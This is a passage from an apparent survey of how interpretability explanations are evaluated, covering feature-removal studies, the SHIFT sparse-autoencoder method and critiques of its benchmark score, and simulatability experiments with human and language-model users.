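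A further experiment aimed to reduce gender bias. For each of two types of error, the researchers measured how far the rates for texts about men and for texts about women each differed from the overall rate, and added the two differences. In a classifier that told surgeons' biographies from nurses', disabling features reduced this sum from 0.250 to 0.163 for one type of error and from 0.338 to 0.149 for the other. In a classifier of abusive language, the same procedure increased the bias, raising the sums from 0.232 to 0.303 and from 0.212 to 0.220. Many of that classifier's features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and workers had kept them because abuse was relevant to the task. Disabling a feature like this removes the good evidence along with the bad. One person then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, which brought both sums below their starting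 values but lowered F1 from 0.783 to 0.743.

### When removal helps

The table of results for religion and clothing largely explains why removing features failed for Wu and colleagues but succeeded in other experiments. Removal improved the model substantially only when the training data had a known fault and the test data came from a different source. The LIME experiment met both conditions, while Wu and colleagues' experiment on film reviews met neither. When the training data had a known fault but the test data came from the same source, the same deletions made the model worse, because the names of frequent posters are good evidence while the same people are posting. When the test data came from a new source but the training data had no obvious fault, there was little for people to fix.

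A small training set helps for a different reason. It gives a model only weak evidence about ordinary words, so people's knowledge can improve the model even if the test data come from the same source as the training data. But a small training set isn't enough by itself. Wu and colleagues' practitioners worked with 400 training reviews and didn't improve the model, while Daee and colleagues' participants worked with 500 and reduced the error. One likely reason is that Daee and colleagues let people give a probability and weighed it against the data, whereas a single "not relevant" from one of Wu and colleagues' practitioners removed a feature completely.

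Wu and colleagues say that their evidence covers only feature selection in text classification, and that they are not dismissing interactive machine learning in general. People might have taken the scores more seriously if the model had been their own, and explanations of how it worked might have led to better choices. They suggest, among other things, showing users an overview of the model before asking for changes, treating users' answers as uncertain evidence, and having users check the training data and the model's errors instead of individual words.

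Their study leaves open whether the practitioners' deletions would have helped on reviews from another source. The researchers could find out without new participants by running the 25 original forests and the 25 edited ones on reviews of restaurants or books.

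## Removing internal features of language models

People could judge the hidden features in FIND one by one because each classifier had only 30. A language model computes far more internal signals, and its individual units, called neurons, seldom respond to one recognisable thing. One neuron in a small model responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, as well as to capital letters and numbers. Nobody could say whether such a neuron should matter for a task.

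In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) convert the neurons' activity into features that people can read, then have a person remove the irrelevant ones from a classifier. They call this method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each layer, a language model represents every word of a text, or part of a word, as a list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, the smaller of the two models in the SHIFT experiment, the list has 512 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

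x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list, and each feature vᵢ is a fixed pattern of 512 numbers. The feature's activation, fᵢ(x), is how strongly that pattern is present. The constant b is the same for every word, and the error ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M have 32,768 features each, but at most a couple of hundred are active on an average word.

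Because only a few features are active at once, each one often responds to something narrow enough to name. The autoencoder is trained without labels for its features, so people infer what a feature means from the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. For example, one feature in Pythia-70M responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes "husband" and "née" more likely.

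Marks and colleagues had machine-learning researchers rate how interpretable such features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random autoencoder features 52.8. The neurons that mattered most to the classifier in the SHIFT experiment averaged 36.0, and the features that mattered most averaged 81.5. Marks and colleagues expect that ratings from the general public would vary more.

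### SHIFT on a set of biographies

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for occupation and gender. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every label right from gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers proceeded as follows:

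1. They trained a classifier that averages the language model's numbers at one layer over all the words of a biography, then takes a weighted sum. The language model itself did not change.
2. They ranked the internal features by their effect on the classifier. A feature's effect is the change in −log p when its activation goes to zero, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Pythia-70M had about half a million features to test, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients instead of switching off each feature in turn. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects, and 46 for the larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B.
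3. They read the examples for each feature and marked those irrelevant to profession, which were 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46. They marked the "husband" feature, for instance, but not one that responds to "RN" and "nurse".
4. They switched off the marked features by setting their activations to zero.
5. As an optional last step, they retrained the weighted sum on the same biased biographies.

In the table below, accuracy on gender is how often the classifier's answer fits the rule that men are professors and women are nurses. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50%. The worst group is the one of the four groups with the lowest accuracy on profession.

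| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Classifier built on 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
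| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

With retraining, SHIFT predicted profession as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, the upper bound. This result is strong because gender still perfectly predicted the labels during retraining, so the classifier could have gone back to using gender if the deletions had left enough information about it. Without retraining, SHIFT did much worse on Gemma, where the deletions also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions.

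The researchers chose features about as well as a program that used the test labels. When the program picked the same number of features, accuracy on profession was the same for Pythia and 4.8 percentage points higher for Gemma. Removing neurons instead of features worked poorly, even when the program used the labels to choose them.

The comparison with random features is less informative. The random features apparently came from the whole autoencoders, where most features would hardly affect this classifier. For Pythia, the researchers marked 55 of the 67 listed features for removal, so any 55 features from the list would have included at least 43 of the same ones. Their judgement was mainly in choosing which listed features to keep, 12 for Pythia and 3 for Gemma. Switching off the whole list would have shown how much that choice added.

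The keyword classifier used no autoencoder. The researchers listed 20 words connected with the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trained a classifier whose only inputs were the similarities between a biography's representation and that of each word. On Gemma, it beat SHIFT without retraining by 14.2 points, but SHIFT with retraining beat it by 4.8 points. As with the religion classifier, the researchers had picked a promising case, because for Gemma they chose the layer at which the original classifier generalised worst.

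### Interpreting a feature before judging it

SHIFT follows the same plan as the LIME experiment, but people judge a model's internal features instead of words. A worker in the LIME experiment who sees "Posting" only has to decide whether the word has anything to do with religion. A person who uses SHIFT must first work out what a feature responds to and then decide whether it matters, and can make a mistake at either step. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described features by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. They also warn that different people may label the same feature differently.

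This extra step could make a successful deletion slightly better evidence of understanding, because someone who correctly recognises a feature for female-related words has learned something about what the model computes. But we can't tell from the gain in accuracy whether they interpreted the feature correctly. Someone who thought the "husband" feature was about family life would have removed it too, with the same effect on the classifier.

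One internal feature can respond to many words, so deleting it may have the same effect as deleting dozens of words. But people can remove only what the autoencoder has learned to represent. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested this by cutting Pythia's autoencoders from 32,768 features to 4,096. They used labels instead of human judgement to choose which features to delete. Accuracy on profession was 80.5% after the deletions and 80.0% after retraining, and the retrained classifier's predictions still matched gender 68.8% of the time. When they trained the small autoencoders further on text resembling the biographies, the retrained classifier's accuracy on profession rose to 93.2%.

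### Deleting gendered words instead

Critics of the SHIFT experiment argued that the biographies were too easy a test, because much simpler edits work about as well. They began with the ten of the 55 features that came from the language model's first step, where each word has the same representation in every context. Removing these features is much like removing particular words. They also deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new classifier on what was left, without any autoencoder.

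| What the researchers removed (Pythia-70M) | Accuracy on profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 marked features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 from the first step | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55, with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words in the text, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

An earlier paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), also supports the critics' result for the first step. It reported 86% for that step alone, against 88% for all the features.

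The task may not need a language model. The critics averaged another model's fixed word representations over each biography and trained a classifier on the averages. With gendered words deleted, the classifier reached 92.7% on the balanced test data.

The result of the comparison depends on the layer. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deleting gendered words gave only 86.5%, well below SHIFT with retraining. The critics also worked mainly with Pythia. For Gemma, Marks and colleagues used no features from the first step, and SHIFT with retraining still reached 95.0%. SHIFT can therefore succeed without features that stand for single words, but this result doesn't show that it would beat word deletion on Gemma.

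The critics wanted tests on tasks where single words are not enough, such as detecting deception. They did not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

Someone who replied to the critique agreed with its main point, but distinguished between whether a method works as intended and whether it beats the alternatives. SHIFT could have failed if switching off features had left enough information for the classifier to relearn the bias. The experiment showed that this did not happen, but it did not show that SHIFT was better than deleting words, and the critics' results suggest that it was not better on this task.

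The reply also raised the possibility that SHIFT worked here only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it might fail wherever word deletion fails. The results without first-step features are weak evidence against this, but only tests on other tasks can settle it.

SHIFT has one advantage over word deletion, according to the same reply. A person has to know that gender is the problem before deleting gendered words, whereas a list of internal features can reveal a correlation that nobody had noticed. This is a good reason to want such a method, but the experiment did not test this advantage, because the researchers had put the correlation into the data themselves. A test would need people who did not know what was wrong with the classifier. Some would see the list of features, and others would read a sample of the training biographies. The second group might do well here,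 since anyone who read twenty biographies could easily notice that all the professors were men.

### Replacing the person with a language model

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic score for sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that a better autoencoder should represent gender and profession by separate features, which would make it easier to remove one without damaging the other. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletions achieve:

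score = (accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) ÷ (upper bound − original accuracy)

For the SHIFT experiment without retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, rated the features in place of a person. For each feature, it received five passages that activated the feature and the five words that the feature promoted most, then rated how related the feature was to each concept from 0 to 4. The program switched off features that had a large effect on the classifier but were rated unrelated to the intended task. Claude often gave related features a 0, so Karvonen and colleagues counted a feature as related if its rating was 1 or more.

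They compared the judge's ratings with their own labels for 60 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They had adjusted the judge's instructions using the same examples, so agreement on new features may be lower.

Across autoencoders, the scores before and after the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so one accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the other (0.81² = 0.66). An autoencoder that does well without the judge will usually do well with it, so the judge changes the ranking fairly little.

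The correlation doesn't show how much the judge contributes to the repair. If the filter raised every score by 0.2, the correlation would be perfect even though the judge had made a large difference. Researchers would need to compare the average scores with and without the filter to measure the judge's contribution. The result would apply only to this judge, and a person who read the features more accurately might contribute more.

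Karvonen and colleagues also describe a version without a judge. A program uses labelled examples to train a second classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender, then switches off the features that affect that classifier most. They found it a good substitute for the version with a judge, and it takes only seconds. The labels partly replace the judge, because someone has already decided which attribute to remove.

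With Gemma, that decision no longer depended on relevance. The classifiers that Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma relied mostly on profession, so removing gender could not improve them much. The researchers removed profession instead and measured accuracy on gender. In the test with professors and nurses, the best autoencoder raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. This is a reasonable way to test whether an autoencoder separates two concepts, but a person reading the biographies would not judge profession unimportant to the original task.

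### A disputed benchmark

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the score as one of eight measures, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. The program computes it from the autoencoder and stored activations alone, without a person or a language model as judge. SHIFT originally depended on human judgement, but its score is now what Doshi-Velez and Kim would call functionally-grounded evaluation.

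Developers use the score to argue that their autoencoders are better. *SAEBench* found that a design called Matryoshka scored best, though it did slightly worse on older measures of how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the model's numbers. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a new training method beat the standard one on the score at every sparsity level tested on Pythia-160M, and presents this as evidence that the features are useful in practice.

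In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote *SAEBench*, disputes that the score measures quality at all. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data made from 16,384 known features, to check how well each recovered them. The comparison also included a perfect autoencoder, built directly from the known features. When the program switched off ten features, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

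The rank correlation between the score and how closely an autoencoder's features matched the true ones depended heavily on how many features were switched off. It was +0.65 with ten features off, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so better autoencoders tended to score worse when 100 or 500 features were off.

Chanin found similar problems with autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features turned off, the score fell as training went on, which would rank an untrained autoencoder above a trained one. With ten turned off, it fell for two of the four autoencoders. The earlier study by Karvonen and colleagues found that scores rose with training on average, but its training runs were much shorter. The score also varied when Chanin repeated the test on the same autoencoder. With ten features turned off, the average score was only 0.174, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.031 for the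 difference to be distinguishable from noise.

Chanin advises researchers not to use the score. The artificial data may not closely resemble a real language model, but the decline during training on Gemma does not depend on those data. With word deletion, a less faithful explanation could lead to a larger gain in accuracy, and the perfect autoencoder's poor result is a measured case of the same problem. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which appeared three months after Chanin's audit, still uses the score and describes a higher one as the sign of a better autoencoder.

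### Finding spurious features automatically

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an automated search for spurious internal features in an image classifier. The researchers used seven classes of picture with known spurious correlations. For each class, they identified one spurious feature from a single picture and switched it off. This worked nearly as well as SpuFix, an existing repair method, so a feature found in one picture also mattered in others of the same class.

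*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for patterns in the text instead of internal features. A language model proposes patterns that seem unnecessary for the task and writes each as a short program that checks a text for it. The researchers use statistical tests to select the patterns that are correlated with a particular label. A language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing their meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier becomes less likely to give that label.

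They tried this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, including negation in the second sentence and words shared by both. The edits confirmed that a classifier based on the language model BERT relied on nine of them, and one based on RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the tenth, which pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pairing had ten times the usual odds of occurring with its label. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it.

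For film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. The statistics had mostly picked out sentiment words, which predict the label because they express the sentiment being classified. A user in a removal study would have to use judgement to distinguish such words from those that correlate with the label but are irrelevant to the task.

The edits are an imperfect check. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can change other parts of a text and often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one pattern. *UNMASK* also can't find shortcuts that no short program can recognise, such as a text's topic or style. An autoencoder feature might represent these, and they would be a harder test of SHIFT than pronouns because nobody could remove them by deleting a few words.

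## Testing whether users can predict or change the model's output

In a removal study, researchers score the repaired model, so they learn little about what users know about the original. Asking users to predict what the original model will do is a more direct test. A model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs, and many researchers treat simulatability as a proxy for understanding.

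### Two kinds of prediction

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, users see a new input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an altered version of the input.

A random forest gave one newsgroup post a 0.414 probability of Christianity. In a forward test, users would read the post and predict which class the forest chooses. In a counterfactual test, they would be told that it chose atheism, then predict what it would choose if "Posting" and "Host" were removed. LIME's scores for those words lead to the right answer, Christianity, because they imply that removing both would raise its probability to about 0.70. Someone who knew only that the words have nothing to do with religion could mark them for deletion but could not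 work out what the forest would choose without them.

Users must not see explanations of the test items in a forward test, because an explanation can give away the answer. LIME's display, for example, includes the predicted probability. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine an explanation that encodes only the model's output. Users who saw it would predict every output correctly but learn nothing about how the model works. Researchers therefore usually explain one set of examples and test users on another set without explanations. In a counterfactual test, users can still see the explanation of the original input, because they are asked about an altered version.

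Users can also score well by giving the true label. The original religion classifier labels 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, so someone who labelled every post correctly would predict its output 94% of the time without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of items that the model got right and wrong, which reduces this strategy's accuracy to 50%. In a test with pictures of birds, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scores matching the model's answer and picking the true species separately.

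Even with these precautions, users learn something from seeing examples of the model's predictions. To measure what the explanations add, researchers need to test how well people do after seeing the same examples without explanations.

### Five methods compared

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks. One judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

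- LIME's scores for five features.
- Anchor, which gives a rule such as "if this word is present, the prediction is almost always positive".
- Decision boundary, a series of small edits that ends by changing the prediction.
- Prototype, which shows the most similar training example, with scores for the features that make it similar.
- A composite of all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for up to 32 new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them. Before seeing any explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on census data. The table shows how many percentage points they gained in the second round, with the same answers grouped first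 by type of data and then by type of test:

| Method | Reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME's on census data (p = 0.014) and Prototype's in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. The study was also small, with 39 tests across ten combinations of method and data, including second tests taken by ten students. The margins of error range from 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a method that raised accuracy by five points.

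Colin and colleagues object that every student did the round without explanations before the round with them. In the forward test, students also reread the 16 examples, so practice may account for some of the gains. Practice is less likely to explain why LIME did so much better on census data than on reviews.

Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite got the highest ratings for both kinds of data, although the composite produced no clear gain on either. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness.

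One of their test items suggests a reason. The model classified "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the condition for that prediction. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", the prediction became negative. A student could reasonably find "bittersweet" a good reason for the first prediction, but Anchor's rule applies only when that word is present, so it doesn't help the student predict the second.

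The forward test also depends on memory. Students could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

### Highlights that stay visible

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) left the explanations visible during the test. Crowd workers read film reviews or newsgroup posts on Christianity and atheism, with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and guessed a neural network's output. When the highlighted words were random, the workers were right 52% of the time on reviews and 62% on posts. When the words came from LIME, which used 5,000 altered copies of each text, the workers were right 85% of the time on reviews and 76% on posts.

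This partly measures how well the highlighted words reveal the answer. A worker who sees "terrific" and "brilliant" highlighted will guess "positive" without knowing anything else about the network. But workers also guess less accurately when the explanation is worse. Nguyen took lists of ten words from a gradient-based method and replaced some of the words with random ones. Accuracy on reviews fell from 86% with no replacements to 80% with two, 76% with four, 74% with six and 65% with eight. The LIME deletion experiment did not include a check like this.

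Workers often mispredicted the network's output when it relied on words that seemed irrelevant. One email was clearly from the atheism group, and most workers guessed atheism, but the network classified it as Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "question". In a removal study, the same workers could have struck out "thank" and "mail" and perhaps improved the network, even though they had misjudged what it would do.

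### Three tasks with pictures

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 crowd workers and based their main results on the 723 who passed the screening. Each worker saw 15 training pictures in three batches of five, with the model's prediction for each picture. After each batch, the worker predicted the model's output for seven new pictures. Workers saw no explanations during these tests, but they could look back at the training examples, so they had less to remember.

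Different workers saw different explanations, about 30 people per group. One group saw none. Another saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye in a picture, made without using the model. These maps served as placebo explanations. The researchers scored each method by its utility:

utility = accuracy of workers who trained with explanations ÷ accuracy of workers who trained without them

They combined the ratios from the three tests, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

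| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The first task used a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background, like the one in the LIME paper. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly. In the last test, workers who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted the classifier's output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those without explanations. The classifier got half the pictures wrong, so workers had to learn that snow counts towards "wolf" and apply this to huskies in snow.

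The second task was to tell leaves of two plant families apart, which lay people can't do without training. Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, but the gains were smaller. The third task used a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped.

Colin and colleagues then checked whether an automatic faithfulness score, based on deleting the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, predicted these results. It predicted them poorly, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful for the dogs and leaves. Nguyen had found moderate correlations between workers' accuracy and similar scores based on deleting words, but her sample included lists of random words, so it varied much more in quality than six established methods do. A deletion score may therefore be able to identify useless explanations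 but not to rank reasonable ones.

The researchers suggest that the methods failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, users don't know whether the model relies on the ears' length, shape or colour. Consistent with this, explanations were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But there were only three tasks, and they also differ in other ways.

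### Editing reviews to change the model's answer

The hotel-review experiment by Arora and colleagues is the closest alternative to a removal study because participants also act on words highlighted in an explanation. However, they change the text instead of the model.

The 173 participants were crowd workers, about 25 in each of seven groups. Each spent 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they would not forget what they had learned. For each review, they did the following:

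1. They guessed whether the model would call it genuine or fake.
2. They saw the model's answer and its confidence. In training, all groups except the two control groups also saw highlighted words.
3. They had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident, and ideally changed its answer. The confidence updated as they typed, and in training so did the highlights.

Participants could not make edits that changed the experience the review described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not add a complaint about the staff.

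Two groups used a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, and the other five used BERT. One BERT group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from integrated gradients. Two others saw the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class. This second linear model gave the same answer as BERT for 88.2% of a large set of reviews.

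| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Answers changed, training | Answers changed, test | Fall in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
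| BERT, weights of the imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, weights and word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

The explanations helped much more while people could see them. Participants who saw the linear model's weights changed its answer over four times as often as the control group, but in the test, when the weights were hidden, the two groups did so almost equally often. Participants who had seen the weights still lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more than the control group in the test. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level in their text but only at the 10% level in a table, where the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0. The evidence that participants learned something lasting from the weights is therefore weak.

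LIME and integrated gradients made no significant difference in the BERT test. Participants did not ignore LIME, since the first word they replaced in a review was among the top fifth of the words it highlighted 67% of the time, a higher share than with any other explanation. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words the other methods highlighted.

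Only the weights together with the word list clearly improved results in the test. This combination raised the share of changed answers by about 19 percentage points over the BERT control group (95% interval 11 to 27). The weights alone raised it by about 7 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. Participants with the list evidently remembered some of it, since 18% of their insertions and 17% of their deletions in the test included words from it.

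If the highlights showed "My" and "family" as signs of a fake review, participants had to remember this when they edited a new review without highlights. Deletion does not require knowing which class a word supports.

Even so, participants could change the model's answers with very little understanding. They also saw the model's confidence during the test and made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so some of their success came from trial and error. Much of the rest may have come from remembering a few words from the list.

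### Reaching a target by accident

In a study of house prices, some participants liked inaccurate explanations because they made the task easier. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network in the ordinary way and rewarded another during training for being easy to approximate with a simple sum. LIME's explanations are more accurate for the second kind of network.

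Crowd workers saw both networks side by side and had to bring each one's predicted price into a target range. At each step they could raise or lower one feature of the house by a fixed amount, and an explanation showed how far each change should move the predicted price. The features had no names, so workers could not use what they knew about houses. The researchers excluded 6 of the 60 participants for taking an extreme number of steps in at least one round. The remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the easily explained network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose those for the easily explained network, 11 chose those for the ordinary one, and 15 had no preference.

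Most people who preferred the ordinary network said it got them to the target faster. Plumb and colleagues think its inaccurate explanations helped them by chance, since the price sometimes jumped unexpectedly into the target range, which completed the task.

Accurate explanations don't guarantee understanding here either. Plumb and colleagues wrote a program that usually picks the feature whose stated effect is closest to the change it needs, with some randomness to avoid getting stuck in a loop. The program also did better with the easily explained network. A person could follow the same rule by reading a number off the screen at each step, and remember nothing about the network afterwards. The study also compared two networks, not two explanations of the same one. A smoother network may be easier to steer even without explanations, and the researchers did not include a group without them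 to check.

### Explanations of known accuracy

The methods that Colin and colleagues compared differ in appearance as well as faithfulness, so it is hard to say why one helped more than another. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only the accuracy of the explanations. They drew artificial curves, each with one segment that decided its class. The segment contained a peak in class A and a valley in class B, but the rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys, so people could not easily find the segment by eye. A heat map covered the whole segment or was shifted to cover 85%, 70% or 55% of it. The researchers told participants that an AI had classified the curves, but there was no real model.

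The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The heat map stayed visible throughout, but it could not reveal the answer because it showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Share of the deciding segment covered | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who named the pattern |
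|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the 70% and 55% heat maps were nearly useless. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. With fully correct heat maps, some people predicted very well and others hardly better than chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 75% right.

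A test of prediction can therefore detect large losses of faithfulness that a removal study may miss. But accurate prediction does not prove understanding. Of the 23 people in the 100% group who got at least 80% right, only 12 named the correct pattern. Nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found none or described only the heat map. Some may have known more than they could say, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe.

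Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to the accuracy of their predictions only when the heat maps were fully correct. About 40% of participants in the 70% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to chance. In the 100% group, 59% agreed.

The artificial task gave Baer and colleagues exact control, but it has drawbacks. The imaginary AI never made a mistake, so the experiment can't separate learning how the AI works from learning how to do the task. Every group saw a heat map, so it is also unclear whether the less accurate heat maps misled people or just failed to help.

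Some participants described only the highlighted area, not the curve beneath it. People can learn to read an explanation without learning much about the model. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) quizzed 546 people on charts of SHAP scores for house prices. Participants understood plain bar charts as well as they understood a more elaborate design that shows how the scores add up. This helps chart designers, but someone could answer every question about one house without knowing what the model would predict for another.

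### Language models in place of participants

Tests on people cost money, though not always much. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one more method would cost about $50 per task, while Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 on their whole study. To save money, some researchers now have a language model play the user.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these simulated users mostly do the task themselves. When told what the classes were but given no explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions, the simulated users still predicted its output more than 70% of the time on several datasets, although the classifier got half the test items wrong. Always giving the true label would score 50%, so a score of 70% means that they matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed their answers little.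 People may share a classifier's mistakes too, so a study still needs a group without explanations even if it uses equal numbers of items that the classifier got right and wrong.

Hiding the class names caused another problem. When the names became "Class_0" and "Class_1", the best explanation just named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" beside "Class_0". The simulated user learns from this what the label means, but nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation in every test of this kind, to show how much a method can gain by revealing the label.

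Simulated users can still help researchers choose what to test on people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how three other models would answer a question about a passage, given their answers to an earlier question about it. Giving it the most important word in the input changed its accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Giving it the most important sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, and giving it the other model's step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 24 points.

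The reasoning may have helped mainly because it contained information about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama itself. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on which model produced the reasoning.

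## Testing whether explanations help users decide and find faults

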